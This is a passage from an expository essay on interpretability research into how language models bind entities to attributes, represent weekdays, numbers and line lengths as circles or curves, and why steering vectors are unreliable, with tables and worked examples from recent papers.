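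Each test text made six statements about two people. The table gives the share of texts for which a method got all six right, and the average overlap between the method's statements and the true ones. Overlap is the number of statements in both sets divided by the number in either, so a method that gets five right and one wrong scores 5/7, or 0.71.

| Text | Probe: all six right | Probe: overlap | Asking the model: all six right | Asking the model: overlap |
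|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences after "Always answer the opposite" | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |

The researchers had trained the probes only on simple English sentences, so the overlap on Spanish stories is impressive. The last row is less surprising than it looks, since a model that follows the instruction has to identify the right answer to avoid it. In a harder test, the researchers used a version of the model that they had trained to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. Its answers had no overlap with the truth, while the probes still reached 0.68. But with three people, the tag comparison didn't clearly distinguish the second from the third.

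In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) studied cases where models get a pairing wrong without any such training. They gave 16 models eight random noun-action pairs, then 64 random tokens, then a question about one of the nouns. In the 14 models with enough errors to study, a linear probe at the end of the question identified the correct action for about 32% of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% by chance. When the researchers changed only the noun in the question, the probe's output tended to change too.

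They then shifted the activation away from the action the model had chosen and towards the one the probe had read. In eight models, under a slightly different set-up, this raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, although it also made between 3% and 36% of the previously correct answers wrong. A random shift of the same size corrected far fewer errors. So a probe can read the right pairing from the activation even when the model gives another answer. But the probe read the activation at the end of the question, where the model may already have looked up the action, so this experiment tests retrieval more than the stored tags. A separate replication that used a fixed layer and strength corrected few errors outside the Pythia family.

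### Where binding breaks down

With two or three pairs, the tag behaves like a place in a queue: "first pair", "second pair". Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether this is enough for longer lists. They worked with nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and designed pairs of texts for which different lookup methods would give different answers. For example:

- The first text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves.
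- The second says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves.

The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the second text into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer.

| What the copied vector specifies | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The second pair in the list | jam |
| The pair that contains "Ann" | ale |
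| The word "pie", wherever it is | pie |

All three happened. In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and the end, but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from nearby groups, which suggests that the model had only approximate information about position there. A formula combining the three methods matched Gemma 2 2B's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than giving all 20 groups equal probability.

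A transformer needs something like the pointer to "pie" because attention can look only backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain "tea", so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a name with "tea" attached. To check that the copied vector held a pointer and not the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second text whose answer, "cod", was missing from the first. The model didn't answer "cod" with that vector, but it did when they copied the vector from one layer later.

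*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) found the same weakness with an automatic method. In lists of ten groups, the positional account of Gemma 2 2B held for the first three groups and the last, but deteriorated for the middle six. This may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

Binding is harder still when objects move. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which objects go in and out of boxes. Probes on the last token of Llama 3.1 70B found no consistent record of the contents of all the boxes. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, probes can read nearly the whole board at the latest move. A language model may instead work out the contents of one box when a question requires it, though a failed linear probe can't rule out a record in some other form. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity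 tracking* (2026) studied how a model updates its pairings after a single swap. It has the same limitation, because its interventions assume that the tags are approximately linear.

### Binding depends on the training data

Fodor and Pylyshyn expected a system's design to guarantee that it could recombine parts freely. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found that training data mattered more than design. They gave small transformers three arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by the first two tokens of a new sequence, which the models had to complete in the same pattern.

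To test whether the model had a general entry for the roles A and B, the researchers averaged the activations at the example's third token over many sequences of each pattern. They then subtracted one average, added the other, and counted how often the model switched to the other pattern's answer. With two patterns and a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the model switched in 5% of cases, although it solved new problems well. With ten patterns, it switched in 95% of cases. With two patterns but a vocabulary of 500 or more, it switched almost every time.

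In another experiment, every token appeared in only one role during training. The models still scored near the maximum on similar problems, but exchanging the averages had almost no effect. They had apparently learned which tokens go where, so they didn't have to represent role separately. Transformers with altered attention, and even networks made only of MLPs, developed the role entries when the data were varied enough. A task with pairs of entities and attributes gave similar results. So a network can learn to separate a thing from its place in a structure, but high accuracy alone doesn't show that it has.

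### Why a week makes a circle

Quantities cause a different problem, as when a model has to work out which day comes four days after Saturday. If the days were numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and one entry held the day as a graded amount, adding 4 to Saturday's 5 would give 9, which isn't a day. The model would have to detect this and subtract 7. An on/off entry for Saturday is even less useful, because it can record only whether the day is Saturday. Seven such entries, one for each day, can represent any day, but combining seven possible days with seven possible shifts takes a table of 49 cases.

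A circle avoids both problems. Put day *d* at the angle *d* × 360°/7:

day *d* = (cos(*d* × 51.4°), sin(*d* × 51.4°))

Saturday is at 257°. Adding four days adds 206°, which gives 463°. A full turn is 360°, so this is the same as 103°, the angle for Wednesday. A later layer can read the answer by taking the dot product of the vector at this angle with the vector for each day. Wednesday scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday score 0.62, and the other four days score below zero.

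The network still has to combine the two angles. The rule is

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* × cos *b* − sin *a* × sin *b*

with a similar one for the sine. An MLP can only approximate these multiplications, but it needs four products, and they are the same for every day and every shift.

Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders to search for features that need several dimensions and can't be split into simpler ones. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that these models use the circles when they add days or months. The interventions matter because models can arrange cyclic concepts in a circle without using it for the computation, as in work by Feucht and co-authors that Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim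 (2026) cite in *Spokes, not a Ring*.

### A ring or seven points

Engels and colleagues also reported that words for early or late times of day shift a weekday's activation towards the day before or after. This suggests that models represent the time of the week continuously, with Monday evening between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues tested that idea, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B.

Gupta and colleagues fitted a ring through the average activations for the seven days of the week and moved the activation around it in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output hardly changed near each day's average and changed quickly in between. The response was smoother when they made the same movement at layer 28, close to the output, which may be why an earlier study by Wurgaft and co-authors found gradual changes. Small changes to the activation also affected later layers least when the activation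 was near one of the seven averages, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that real text produces activations there.

Next they looked for texts that would fill the gaps between days. In sentences like "It was 9 pm on Monday", clock times rotated the day's activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", rotated it by a similar amount. The model represented the time of day, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring.

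The steering results match the measurements. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and looked at the hour the model predicted. Moving the activation for "Wednesday" along the ring had almost no effect on the hour, but moving it the same distance in the direction that separates late from early, outside the ring, shifted the hour by one to two hours. When a text left it unclear which of two days was meant, the activation mostly moved along the line from the centre through one of the days, rather than to a point between them on the ring. Uncertainty therefore seemed to change the activation's length more than its angle.

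This brings the weekdays closer to a checklist than the first results suggested. The model seems to have seven distinct states, whose strength may vary with the model's confidence. This doesn't undermine the arithmetic, because adding whole days needs only the seven points. But their arrangement still fits the checklist poorly. Seven entries at right angles would all be equally far apart, whereas on a circle each day overlaps with its neighbours, and the addition depends on that overlap.

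### Spirals and curves

Numbers keep increasing, but their final digits repeat. A 2025 study by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit additions on a spiral, or helix. Lee and colleagues list the study among the counterexamples to the strong linear hypothesis.

In a simplified helix, the height is the number itself and the angle makes one full turn for every ten, so 27 has an angle of 252° and 35 has an angle of 180°. Adding the angles gives 432°, or 72° after a full turn, which stands for a final digit of 2. If the heights also place the answer between 57 and 66, it must be 62. The advantage is that the model can find the exact answer from a rough size and a precise last digit, without storing 62 accurately on a single scale. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add by combining rotations in this way.

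A model has to work out line length for itself. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines of a fixed width. They found that the model represents its character count as a position on a curve that winds through several dimensions of the stream. Attention heads rotate this curve to compare the count with the line's width. Changing the count's position on the curve changed the model's prediction of a line break. A later Claude model could use this kind of count to break its lines while the Jacobian lens showed no numbers.

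A straight line would work badly for such a comparison. Attention compares vectors with dot products, and along a straight line the dot product only rises or only falls as the count increases. A head tuned to a count of 40 would respond even more strongly to 60. On a curve, the dot product can peak at 40 and fall on both sides, just as Wednesday scored higher than Tuesday and Thursday.

### Can a list describe a curve?

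A defender of the checklist has two good replies. The first is that a circle spans two directions, so two weighted sums fully recover a position on it. The position can still be read linearly, but neither sum is a fact about the text that a person would put on a list. If Monday is at 0°, for example, a first coordinate of 0.62 means "Tuesday or Sunday", and the second coordinate is needed to distinguish them.

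The other reply is to cover the curve with local features, each active over a short stretch, as sparse autoencoders tend to do. Suppose one feature peaks at a count of 35 and the next at 50, and each falls linearly to zero at its neighbour's peak. At a count of 40, the first has an activation of 0.67 and the second 0.33. But the first also has an activation of 0.67 at a count of 30, so finding the count requires both activations.

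A dictionary could have ten entries for the length of a line or a hundred. More entries make the description more precise, but there is no natural number of them, which is feature splitting again. Editing also becomes harder. To change the count from 40 to 50, a researcher has to lower the entry for 40 and raise the entry for 50 by matching amounts, because raising the entry for 50 alone produces an activation that doesn't lie on the curve.

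Both replies work as approximations, which are good enough for many purposes. But the list no longer shows that its ten entries belong to one quantity, or which entries are neighbours, so someone would have to add that information separately.

### Features that lean on each other

Ordinary concepts with no obvious order are also geometrically related. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) compares Llama models with a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. For each of 32 scales, the researchers computed a direction by averaging the differences between the activations for ten pairs of opposites.

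A word's position along these directions matched the human ratings fairly well, with correlations from just over 0.3 to above 0.8. The directions also overlapped, which matters more for the independence claim. If all 32 had been at right angles to each other, any three dimensions could have explained only 9% of their variation. The top three explained over 45% in the 3-billion-parameter model and over 33% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Scales that people tend to rate alike also had similar directions.

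The overlap affects behaviour. Kozlowski and Boutyline moved the activation for a word such as "piano" towards "beautiful", then prompted the model to choose whether the word was more associated with "soft" or "hard". The change made "soft" a more likely answer. Across all the scales, these side effects were stronger when two directions were more closely aligned. They were weaker in the larger model, but so were the intended effects.

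The arithmetic of directions predicts this, because adding one direction also raises the reading on any other that points partly the same way. Well-chosen reading vectors can cancel some of this overlap, but these models evidently don't cancel all of it. The remaining overlap may be useful, because beautiful things tend to be described as soft, and a shared direction would let the model use that association. The method may also exaggerate the overlap, since most words for beauty also express approval, and the averages would include both.

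### Directions that don't steer

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis (Braun, 2025), cites work by Tan and co-authors in which steering, or adding a behaviour's direction, helped on average but did nothing for some examples and had the opposite effect on others. Some behaviours hardly responded at all. If a behaviour had one entry on the checklist with a single strength, adding its direction should strengthen the behaviour in every text.

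Braun tested Llama 2 7B Chat to find the reason, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The steering vector for each set was the average difference between the activations for answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along that vector.

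An average difference describes individual examples well only if their differences point in similar directions. If two examples have differences of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the average is (0.9, 0.3), and adding it moves each example by 0.9 in the direction of its own difference. If the differences are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), the average is (0.2, 0.4), and adding it moves each example by only 0.2 in that direction. The second average describes neither example well, even though it may still look like a direction for the behaviour.

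Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, and curved representations would have this effect, but the correlations would look much the same if the model had several separate features that the researchers had grouped under one name, or no feature for the behaviour at all. Another of Braun's results also counts against a single checklist entry for each behaviour. Steering vectors from seven ways of writing the training prompts pointed in noticeably different directions, yet they worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.
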